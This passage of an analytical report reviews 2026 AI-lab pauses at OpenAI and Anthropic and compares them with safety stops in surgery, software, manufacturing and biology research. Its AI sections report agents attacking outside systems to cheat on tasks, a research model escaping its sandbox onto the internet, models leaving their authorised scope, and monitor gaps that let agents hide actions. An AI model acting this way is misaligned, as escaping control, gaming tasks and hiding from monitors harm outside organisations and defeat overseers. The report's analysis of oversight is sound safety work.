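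On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Because OpenAI had tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the danger, they were in place 25 days earlier than if it had waited to be sure.

The August pause also closed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had focused on staff use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs, leaving some other work with tools unmonitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. For Astra, it requires monitoring for any use with tools. OpenAI also cut its riskier work off from the internet, with controls meant to prevent one compromised run from opening a way out on its own.

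OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Its best evidence that Astra was safer came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

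That is a large difference, but a clean record doesn't rule out a low error rate, as with the retailer's refunds. If OpenAI ran 100 tests without a failure, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, or about 30 agents in a research run of 1,000. A test built from the last incident is also better at detecting a repeat than a new kind of failure.

The pauses led to one change in the public product. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it planned to include monitoring that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops a task that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If software is using Astra through the API, the task ends. This is a production pause limited to one task for one customer. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially during long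 agent runs. The test for restarting is weaker than the one for research runs, because the user who approves the action usually wants the task finished.

### The September pause

On 20 September a research model got out of its closed environment and gained limited access to the internet. The 20th is the correct date, though some reports give 2 September, which may be a typo. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to the 20th. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. Fortune reported that month that the escape had happened "last weekend", and 20 September was a Sunday, while the 2nd was a Wednesday.

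On 18 August, OpenAI said it had defined its new requirements but only partly put them in place. It restarted its largest run ten days later, and the escape came 23 days after that. One of the main aims of the August work was to keep research models off the internet, and the pause did not achieve it. A longer pause might have caught the error, but nobody outside the company can tell.

OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, but in September it began the pause on the day of the escape. The September incident was far smaller, involving limited access rather than an attack on another company. Better monitoring probably explains the faster response, but one model may also be easier to notice in a training run that engineers are already watching.

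OpenAI's leaders wrote that the September pause covered reinforcement learning, internal inference and evaluation, and that it came at "a real competitive cost", according to a summary of their essay in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

OpenAI's main fix was to train its frontier models offline. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026) describes an environment the company built where models can learn to browse pages, run searches and use applications without a connection to the live internet. This protects better than a filter, which can let a model out if one setting is wrong. But an imitation of the internet will differ from the real one, so some faults may not show up until customers use the model.

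OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents included a forthcoming cybersecurity version of Astra and another of the company's strongest internal models. OpenAI gave them the source code, the configuration files and notes on possible weaknesses, and in some tests it assumed that the inner safeguards had already failed. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, though OpenAI cautioned that this figure measures the scale of the effort and not the number of faults found.

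The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These were serious enough to let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training, and reported the software flaws to the software's maintainers.

One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers had fixed the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI contacted them, so the pause also made software safer for people with no connection to OpenAI.

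OpenAI would probably have found these flaws without stopping, because the agents attacked copies of the research systems and could have done so while training continued on the originals. But without the pause, models would have trained for 11 days in systems with several escape routes. The pause was useful mainly because it kept frontier models away from those routes until engineers had closed them. It may also have freed staff and computing power to search for flaws.

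OpenAI's case for restarting relied heavily on its monitors. The company reported that its tests had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while keeping their activity hidden. This does not rule out harder routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect, so the finding is reassuring only to the extent that the monitors work.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The findings show that outsiders could spot weaknesses OpenAI had missed. They came from a pilot review earlier in the year, so they do not show that the September repairs failed.

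OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. The Straits Times does not mention any outsider approving the restart. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and published its account on 23 October, so the public could not examine the reasons until three weeks after the decision.

OpenAI has also been reviewing what its models did before the pauses. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. That number covers incidents of any size, and some may have been trivial, but it suggests that the cases in the news were a small part of the total. OpenAI did not need to stop training to search its records, and it might have found the incidents sooner if it had started looking before July.

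### The release OpenAI shelved

During the September pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' 28 September summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This is the most convincing of OpenAI's stops in one respect: the company found the fault before the public had the model, so it had no harm to undo and no customers to move to a substitute. But the evidence is second-hand, and "shelved" could mean that the company was delaying the release until it fixed the fault or that it was abandoning the model. A delay needs a test for when the release can go ahead, and the reports do not describe one.

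The result also weakens a claim OpenAI made four weeks earlier. On 1 September it called Astra its most aligned model to date and highlighted the model's tendency to stay within its authorised scope. The next version fell short on that point, so a developer can't assume that a good test result for one version will hold for the next, even when the version number barely changes.

### Anthropic's delays

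Anthropic first halted some of its work in the summer. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. ABC News noted that, unlike in OpenAI's case, the models in the incidents other companies reported had been given internet access, deliberately or by mistake, rather than escaping onto it. On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks.

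Stopping the evaluations removed the immediate danger but also harmed safety, because developers use cyber evaluations to learn what a model can do. A result like Astra's in August can itself trigger a pause. A company that stops testing for too long while it continues training knows less about its newest models, so this kind of halt should be short or cover training as well. Anthropic paused some of its evaluations and some of its training.

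The delay to pretraining is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He presented the six-week delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. The delay's effect is hard to judge because there is no known fault that the company can show it has fixed.

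In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how Anthropic used the time. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that build new models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It set up highly restricted computing clusters to make the weights of its most sensitive models harder to steal. It also began to assess major new training methods before adopting them, to see whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

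The strongest reason to think the delay mattered is that the engineers rebuilding the company's defences would otherwise have been starting a pretraining run, and they could not have done both at once. Unlike OpenAI's tests on copies of its systems, this work would have been hard to do without slowing something else down.

Anthropic also says that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the number, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. They could range from an out-of-date program on a test machine to a flaw that exposed the model weights. Amodei said AI tools were uncovering issues on a similar scale across the industry, so the count may reflect how good the tools have become at finding faults as much as how secure Anthropic's systems now are.

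The decision to restart should depend on how many serious flaws remain, and a second, independent search would help to estimate that. Suppose Anthropic finds 100 flaws in a system and an outside team, working separately, finds 80, of which 40 are on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's search then seems to catch about half of all the flaws, which implies roughly 200 in total. The two teams have found 140 between them, so about 60 are still undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, but it is more useful than a count of repairs.

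Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude is helping to write. OpenAI's experience with Brotli shows why a developer might want to depend less on other people's code. But using Claude this way means that AI-written code will help protect the systems that contain later AI models, so people need to review that code at least as carefully as the code it replaces.

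The restart test for pretraining is vague. WPXI reports that Anthropic will delay pretraining further if, in January, it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Outsiders could check whether the restricted clusters are running or whether the staff have moved, but not whether Anthropic is satisfied, and Anthropic has an interest in building the model. The delay also applies only to the next-generation run. In the meantime, Anthropic could use the computing power it had set aside to improve its existing models, so its products could keep advancing.

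The end of the release hold is even less clearly defined, since it lasts until safety and security measures have kept pace with development. Anthropic had kept releasing models in the months before the hold, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News. The company has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That postponement addresses risks inside the company, which the release hold does not.

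None of this had affected existing customers by 3 December, when Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not change the availability of Anthropic's current models.

### The fourteen-day wait

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next. METR had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

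How much can two weeks slow this down? During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. If research goes s times faster with the new model, a wait of W days sets the next generation back by

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

The table shows this for Anthropic's 14 days and for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The values of s are invented.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old (s) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
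|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR's doubling took a year, and AI was only part of the reason, so a single new model probably speeds up research by much less than two times. If a model speeds up research by 1.25 times, Anthropic's rule delays the next model by under three days, which is hardly noticeable in a process that takes months.

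The rule would matter more if development became very fast. With a 14-day wait, a chain in which each model helps build the next could have at most 26 links a year, however fast the research. A 60-day wait would limit it to six, and a 90-day wait to four. The Straits Times reports Amodei's argument that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. It also reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. For now, the rule serves more to stop a runaway process than to slow ordinary progress.

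Two weeks may also be too short to study the new model properly. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra to concluding that Astra had it. A 14-day wait starting at the first warning would have ended before OpenAI reached that conclusion, while a 60-day wait would have left more than a month to spare. However, OpenAI might have reached it sooner if it had been working to a 14-day deadline.

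Anthropic also decides whether a model is advanced enough for the wait to apply, and which work is exempt as safety or security research. It has to make that second decision even for work that makes models both safer and more capable. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code could make the next model safer and also cheaper to build.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would not have prevented either escape by OpenAI's models. In July the models were undergoing a cybersecurity test, a kind of work that Anthropic's rule allows during the wait. In September the model was still in training, so the wait would not yet have begun.

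## Do short safety stops reduce harm in other fields?

Safety stops in other fields are much shorter than most of the AI pauses of 2026. Surgical teams stop before the first cut to check that they have the right patient, software companies hold back a change until somebody approves it, and workers on Toyota's assembly lines can halt production over a badly fitted part. Researchers have compared results with and without some of these stops, most carefully in surgery.

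### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that operating teams go through aloud before the patient has the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. For the second stage, the "time out", everyone stops together. They introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient, the procedure and the part of the body, and discuss what could go wrong. They also confirm that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if the operation calls for them. If something is missing, the team can usually fix it before going on.

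In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards, recording deaths and complications in hospital for up to 30 days after surgery. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications, such as infections and heavy bleeding, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The complication rate fell at all eight hospitals, though the change was statistically significant at only three.

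One of the eight hospitals accounts for a good part of the gain. Its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, while the share of its patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. Across the other seven, the combined complication rate fell from about 10% to 7%, a smaller but still considerable drop.

Antibiotics can't explain the whole fall in complications. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and teams at one hospital in a rich country already carried out all six for 94% of patients. That rate did not rise with the checklist, yet the complication rate there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may be the reason, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew somebody was counting complications (the Hawthorne effect). The results were much the same whether or not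 a researcher was in the room, but staff knew about the project either way.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months after, covering 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. The whole health system was adopting the checklist, and from July 2010 the province's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

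If the checklist had cut deaths in Ontario by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38%. The Ontario study was easily large enough to rule that out, but not a smaller benefit, since the odds of death after adoption could have been anywhere from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the small drop it found was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

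Both studies compared one period with the next, so anything else that changed in between could have affected the results. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reduced this problem by using a stepped-wedge trial. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, a few weeks apart, in random order. During the rollout, some specialties had the checklist and others did not, so the researchers could separate its effect from a general trend.

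| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario | 2, in Norway |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |
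| How fully teams used it | All six tracked steps for 57% of patients, up from 34% | Hospitals reported 92%, later at least 98% | All three parts in 73% of operations |

Haugen and colleagues emphasise a Norwegian complication rate of 11.5%, which is lower than the one in the table because it covers only operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. Leaving out the others could make the checklist look more effective than it was, since teams may skip it in the most difficult cases. The figure for deaths has the same weakness. By subtraction, about 15% of the operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist led to complications. That is still well below the earlier rate of 19.9%, so either partial use helped or something else was improving too.

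After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the date, the type of surgery and the patient's health, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist as with full use. But they randomised only five specialties and analysed thousands of operations as though each were independent, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. They found that the checklist did not significantly lengthen operations or time in the operating room, and that patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average.

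### Why the surgical studies disagree

The most common explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without really using the checklist. The 98% figure came from the hospitals themselves, which knew that the ministry would publish it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports the doubts of Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety specialist who wrote the study's accompanying editorial. The Norwegian nurses also recorded their own teams' use, but they marked each part separately and reported gaps in a quarter of operations.

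The Norwegian hospitals also put more work into introducing the checklist. According to Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, project members gave advice in the operating rooms. They met the surgical teams after two weeks and again after two months, and displayed the latest figures for checklist use on posters outside the rooms. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme, but the province did not require team training.

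It is harder to show that completing the whole checklist saves patients. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital whose teams did so in only 39% of operations. The odds of death for those patients were 77% lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist, but they were no lower for patients whose teams completed only part of it or none. Some teams may have skipped the checklist because the patient was already in danger. A surgeon rushing to stop heavy bleeding may not wait for introductions, and that patient is more likely to die with or without the checklist. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

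The 2019 Norwegian analysis, which covers 3,702 operations in three specialties at the larger hospital, shows the same problem. Before the hospital introduced the checklist, 55% of patients had antibiotics before the incision. Afterward, 69% did when teams used the full checklist, but only 46% did when teams used none of it. Skipping the checklist can hardly have made care worse than before it existed, so the operations without it, or the teams doing them, must have been different to begin with. Even so, surgical infections across all the operations fell from 7.4% to 3.6% after the checklist came in, and antibiotics and better warming of patients are plausible reasons.

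Ontario's patients also had less to gain. About 61% went home the same day, a fifth had eye operations, and their death rate started at half that of the eight hospitals. Among emergency patients, who were at much greater risk, deaths fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, again not a statistically significant change. The administrative records that Urbach and colleagues used can omit some complications but are unlikely to omit deaths.

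Later research has not settled the disagreement. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms after hospitals introduced the checklist, according to a study summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The rate had barely been falling beforehand, and patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of it may have contributed to the fall.

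Results can be mixed even within one study. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall infections and deaths hardly changed. When researchers compare many kinds of surgery, a few large changes are likely to appear by chance. Missing detail also makes the results hard to interpret. Of the 300 studies covered by *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, only 38% give any description of how teams completed the checklist.

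The checklist probably prevents harm when teams use it properly, though less than the 2009 results suggested. Ordering hospitals to use it and report their own compliance is not enough to produce a large improvement.

### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies hold every change to their software until a group outside the development team approves it. The group, often called a change advisory board, may meet weekly or less often. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now owned by Google, surveys software workers about how their teams operate and perform. One of its measures is the change fail rate, the share of changes to a live service that cause a failure somebody has to fix.

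DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in its 2019 survey, approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with worse delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that a more formal external review was associated with a lower change fail rate. Its explanation is that changes pile up while they wait for approval, so companies release them in larger batches. If each change has a 2% chance of being faulty, a release of 30 changes has a 45% chance of containing at least one fault. When the service breaks, engineers have 30 changes to check.

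AI models have a version of this problem. OpenAI attributed the flattery in its April 2025 GPT-4o update partly to combining changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. Holding updates back for a review and then releasing them together would make such combinations more common.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the team review each change as part of the development work, with automated tests and monitoring to catch what the reviewer misses. DORA thinks boards are too far from the code to understand its implications and should spend their time on coordination and major business decisions. High-risk changes should still get additional scrutiny. DORA also warns against adding approvals after a failure, because longer waits lead to larger batches of changes, which cause more failures and prompt calls for still more approvals.

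Two other sources agree at least in part. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim that the software vendor Kosli quotes, found that teams needing external approval were slower to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure, with no difference in the change fail rate. The book rests on the same series of surveys as DORA's conclusions, so it is not independent confirmation. *The New Change Management*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, draws on separate research. It found that effective change management was associated with much better availability, but that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, was not.

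These findings are weaker evidence than the surgical trials. The same people described their approval process and estimated their failure rate, and someone frustrated with a board may judge both harshly. Companies with fragile systems are also more likely to set up boards, which would hide any benefit. DORA's overall performance measure includes the speed and frequency of software releases, so a waiting period worsens the score almost by definition.

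The change fail rate also counts every failure equally, however severe. A board that prevented one catastrophic release in 500 would lower the rate by only 0.2 percentage points, too little for a survey to detect. For the most dangerous AI systems, preventing that one release might be the whole purpose of the review. The surveys are therefore evidence against sending routine changes to a distant board, but they give little reason to drop independent review where a single failure could be disastrous.

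### Stopping the assembly line

Pulling Toyota's Andon cord does not usually stop the line. According to *The Toyota Way* (2004) by Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who studied the company for decades, a pull turns on a light on an overhead board that shows where the problem is. The team leader then walks over while the car keeps moving towards the end of its workstation. On a line that turns out a car every minute, the leader may have 15 to 30 seconds. If that is enough time to deal with the problem, the leader cancels the alarm and the line keeps moving.

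If a problem on a Toyota assembly line isn't fixed by the time the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops, but only in that section. Toyota keeps a few cars between sections, so the next section can continue for several minutes before it runs out of work. The team later asks "why" repeatedly until it finds what made the mistake possible.

The best-known evidence that Toyota's methods improve quality comes from a factory in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982. It reopened two years later as a joint venture run by Toyota, and most of its workers came from the old plant. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos reported that the Fremont plant had about 45 assembly defects per 100 cars in 1987. Toyota's own plant at Takaoka had about the same number, while a General Motors plant in Massachusetts had around 130.

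That comparison does not isolate the effect of the cord, because Toyota also trained the workers, reorganised them into teams, promised them more secure jobs and changed how parts reached the line. John Paul MacDuffie (1995), who studied 62 car plants worldwide, found that such practices affected productivity and quality more together than individually. A company that installs a cord but punishes workers for pulling it should not expect Toyota's results.

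The cord also works only for problems that workers can see. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. Workers on the line had fitted those pedals as designed.

### What an AI review could copy

The stops with the best evidence check for specific, known failures that people can correct immediately, such as a missed antibiotic before an operation. The closest AI equivalent is a short check before a step that is hard to undo, such as installing a new model version or giving an agent access to payments. The online retailer whose agent paid wrong refunds could run this check before each update. The engineer, the head of refunds and the person on duty would confirm that the new version had passed the stored test conversations, that the refund filter was on, and that the person on duty knew how to cut off payments. This would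 take minutes, and the update would wait until somebody fixed any problem they found.

A check like that could also have caught some of the mistakes behind the incidents of 2026. For example, a team that had to confirm aloud before each run that the test environment was closed might have noticed that it had accidentally given a model internet access. The check would not have prevented the September escape at OpenAI. The team would have confirmed that the network filter was on, but the model got out through a gap nobody knew about.

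AI companies can learn only a limited amount from surgery, mainly because the surgical checklist deals with known risks. Doctors already know, for example, that late antibiotics cause infections. A developer that wants to know whether a new model deceives its users, or what a skilled attacker could do with it, has to investigate, and a five-minute stop is too short for that. The surgical trials support routine checks but provide little evidence about production pauses of several weeks.

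Toyota's system offers a way to stop one piece of work without stopping the rest. The retailer could hold only the refunds that look doubtful until a supervisor has examined them. If the software flagged 2% of refunds, the checks would take staff under two hours a day instead of 83. If the supervisor found the same fault repeatedly, the retailer could switch off refunds altogether. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra similarly stops a single suspicious task.

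However, the agent should not be the only one deciding what to flag. On an assembly line, one worker can notice another's mistake. Monday's agent detected nothing wrong with its refunds, so it would not have stopped any of them. The retailer also needs separate software or staff to flag problems, and the staff need to know that a false alarm will not count against them.

The reviewers should also be close enough to the system to understand the change, which is where DORA's change boards fall short. That can conflict with independence, because the people who know a system best often built it and want it to ship. A colleague from the same team could review routine updates, while someone with no stake in the launch reviews changes that give the system new powers or expose many more people to it. Surgical teams partly combine knowledge with independence, since the nurse and the anaesthetist know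 the case but do not perform the operation.

Companies should measure whether people carry out the checks rather than rely on their reports. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of surgical checklists, but patient outcomes improved little. A developer could have an outsider sit in on a random sample of reviews, or occasionally submit an update with a planted fault. If reviewers approve a version that fails the stored tests, the review has become a formality.

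A company with several AI systems could go further and copy the Norwegian trial. If it ran twelve customer-service agents for different brands, staff could first check a random sample of each agent's answers for three months. The company could then introduce the pre-update stop for one agent a month, in random order, and continue the sampling unchanged. Comparing agents that had the stop with those still waiting for it would separate its effect from the general improvement in AI models. Twelve agents would give only a rough estimate, and the method could not measure rare disasters. But within about fifteen months the company would know whether the stops were greatly reducing ordinary errors, and how many updates they had delayed.

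## What did long halts change in biology, medicine and aviation?

Finding out how dangerous something is takes longer than a surgical checklist, so biologists, drug regulators and aviation authorities have sometimes halted work for months or years. Most of these halts led to new rules, but it is harder to show that they prevented harm, partly because in several cases the feared harm had never happened.

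### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In the summer of 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, lectured in Sicily on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people discussed the hazards until around midnight. Berg postponed his next step, which was to put the tumour virus's genes into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut.

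On 26 July 1974, Berg and other members of a National Academy of Sciences committee published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The letter only advised caution about a third kind, joining animal DNA to plasmids, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method of gene cloning, also signed the letter.

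The letter had no legal force, but by most accounts scientists complied. Three working groups spent the next months assessing the hazards of plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. About 150 people then met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty on biological weapons that governments brought into force a month later.

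The participants lifted most of the halt after seven months. They recommended stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk and kept the most dangerous ones off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into binding guidelines for its grant holders. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and three levels of biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

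Later tests under containment suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than people had feared, so nobody can credit the halt with preventing an outbreak. In one test, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria inside a maximum-security laboratory, then exposed mice to the bacteria. The team reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines several times from the end of the 1970s.

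The halt produced a set of rules that let the work go ahead while scientists learned how risky it was. It also held up little research, since it covered a few kinds of experiment for seven months. But most of the people who decided to restart the work were in the field and wanted to do the experiments, and they discussed only laboratory safety, leaving aside weapons and the ethics of changing human genes.

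### Gain-of-function research

"Gain of function" means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The controversial experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two teams changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person.

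*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes two halts that followed. In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this type of H5N1 work for 60 days, then extended the halt, which lasted a year. The same people, with one addition, declared it over in January 2013, a month before the US health department issued its rules for funding such work.

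The second halt began on 17 October 2014, when the White House paused federal funding in response to a run of accidents at government laboratories that year. Staff had shipped live anthrax when they meant to send dead samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a virus that researchers had enhanced, so they were evidence about laboratory safety in general.

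The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Funding agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the New York Times in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since allowed ten of them to proceed. The number of exemptions suggests either that the pause had stopped work the government needed or that exemptions were easy to get.

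The pause was to last until the government had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy. The review included two public symposia, an analysis of risks and benefits by a private contractor, and recommendations from a board of outside experts. NIH also commissioned an ethics paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*. The expert board reported in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. Turning its advice into rules took another 19 months, and the health department lifted the pause in December 2017.

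Other departments never wrote their own rules. Epstein notes that the pause therefore stayed in force for them, although the lack of rules could be mistaken for permission.

The new framework defined dangerous work by its expected result instead of by a list of viruses. If researchers could reasonably expect to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen, a health department panel above the funding agency had to review the proposal. The panel could block funding, but its approval did not oblige the agency to fund the work. Reviewers considered eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question. They also asked whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, since there is little benefit in studying a danger that only the research would create.

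Only four projects went through this review in about seven years. The pause had frozen two of them, and the panel approved both with changes to reduce the risk. It funded only the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth. Epstein cites a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work was escaping review.

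NIH had tried a numerical trigger on a related project. It decided that the pause did not cover a grant for coronavirus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but it required the researchers to stop and tell NIH if any of the project's hybrid viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified virus. In 2021 NIH told Congress that the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH maintains that the viruses in the project were genetically too different to have become the cause of Covid-19. The episode still shows that a precise threshold is weak when it relies on researchers to report whether they have crossed it.

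The pause gave the government time to write better rules. There is no sign that it reduced accidents with enhanced viruses, because nobody had recorded any for comparison. It applied only to federal funding, so a private company or a foreign government could have continued the research.

### The 2025 order

The government replaced these rules in May 2024 with a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes how institutions had prepared for it by the time President Trump signed an order on 5 May.

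The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. It gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write one. They finished on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Because restarting depended on the government completing its policy, researchers could do nothing to make it happen sooner.

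The suspension reached well beyond pandemic viruses. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They were to remain suspended under the new policy.

That policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is based on the view that some research is too dangerous to do anywhere. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), work classed as dangerous can no longer get federal money. Borderline projects may still qualify after review by their institution and an independent government-wide body. For banned work, the pause has therefore become a permanent end to federal support.

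Some scientists who favour strict rules were uneasy about the new US rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) mentions fears that vague wording would make it harder to tell what the government will fund. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thought the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. After 14 years of halts and reviews, the government still has no stable definition of the work it wants to stop.

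### What the stem-cell limits cost

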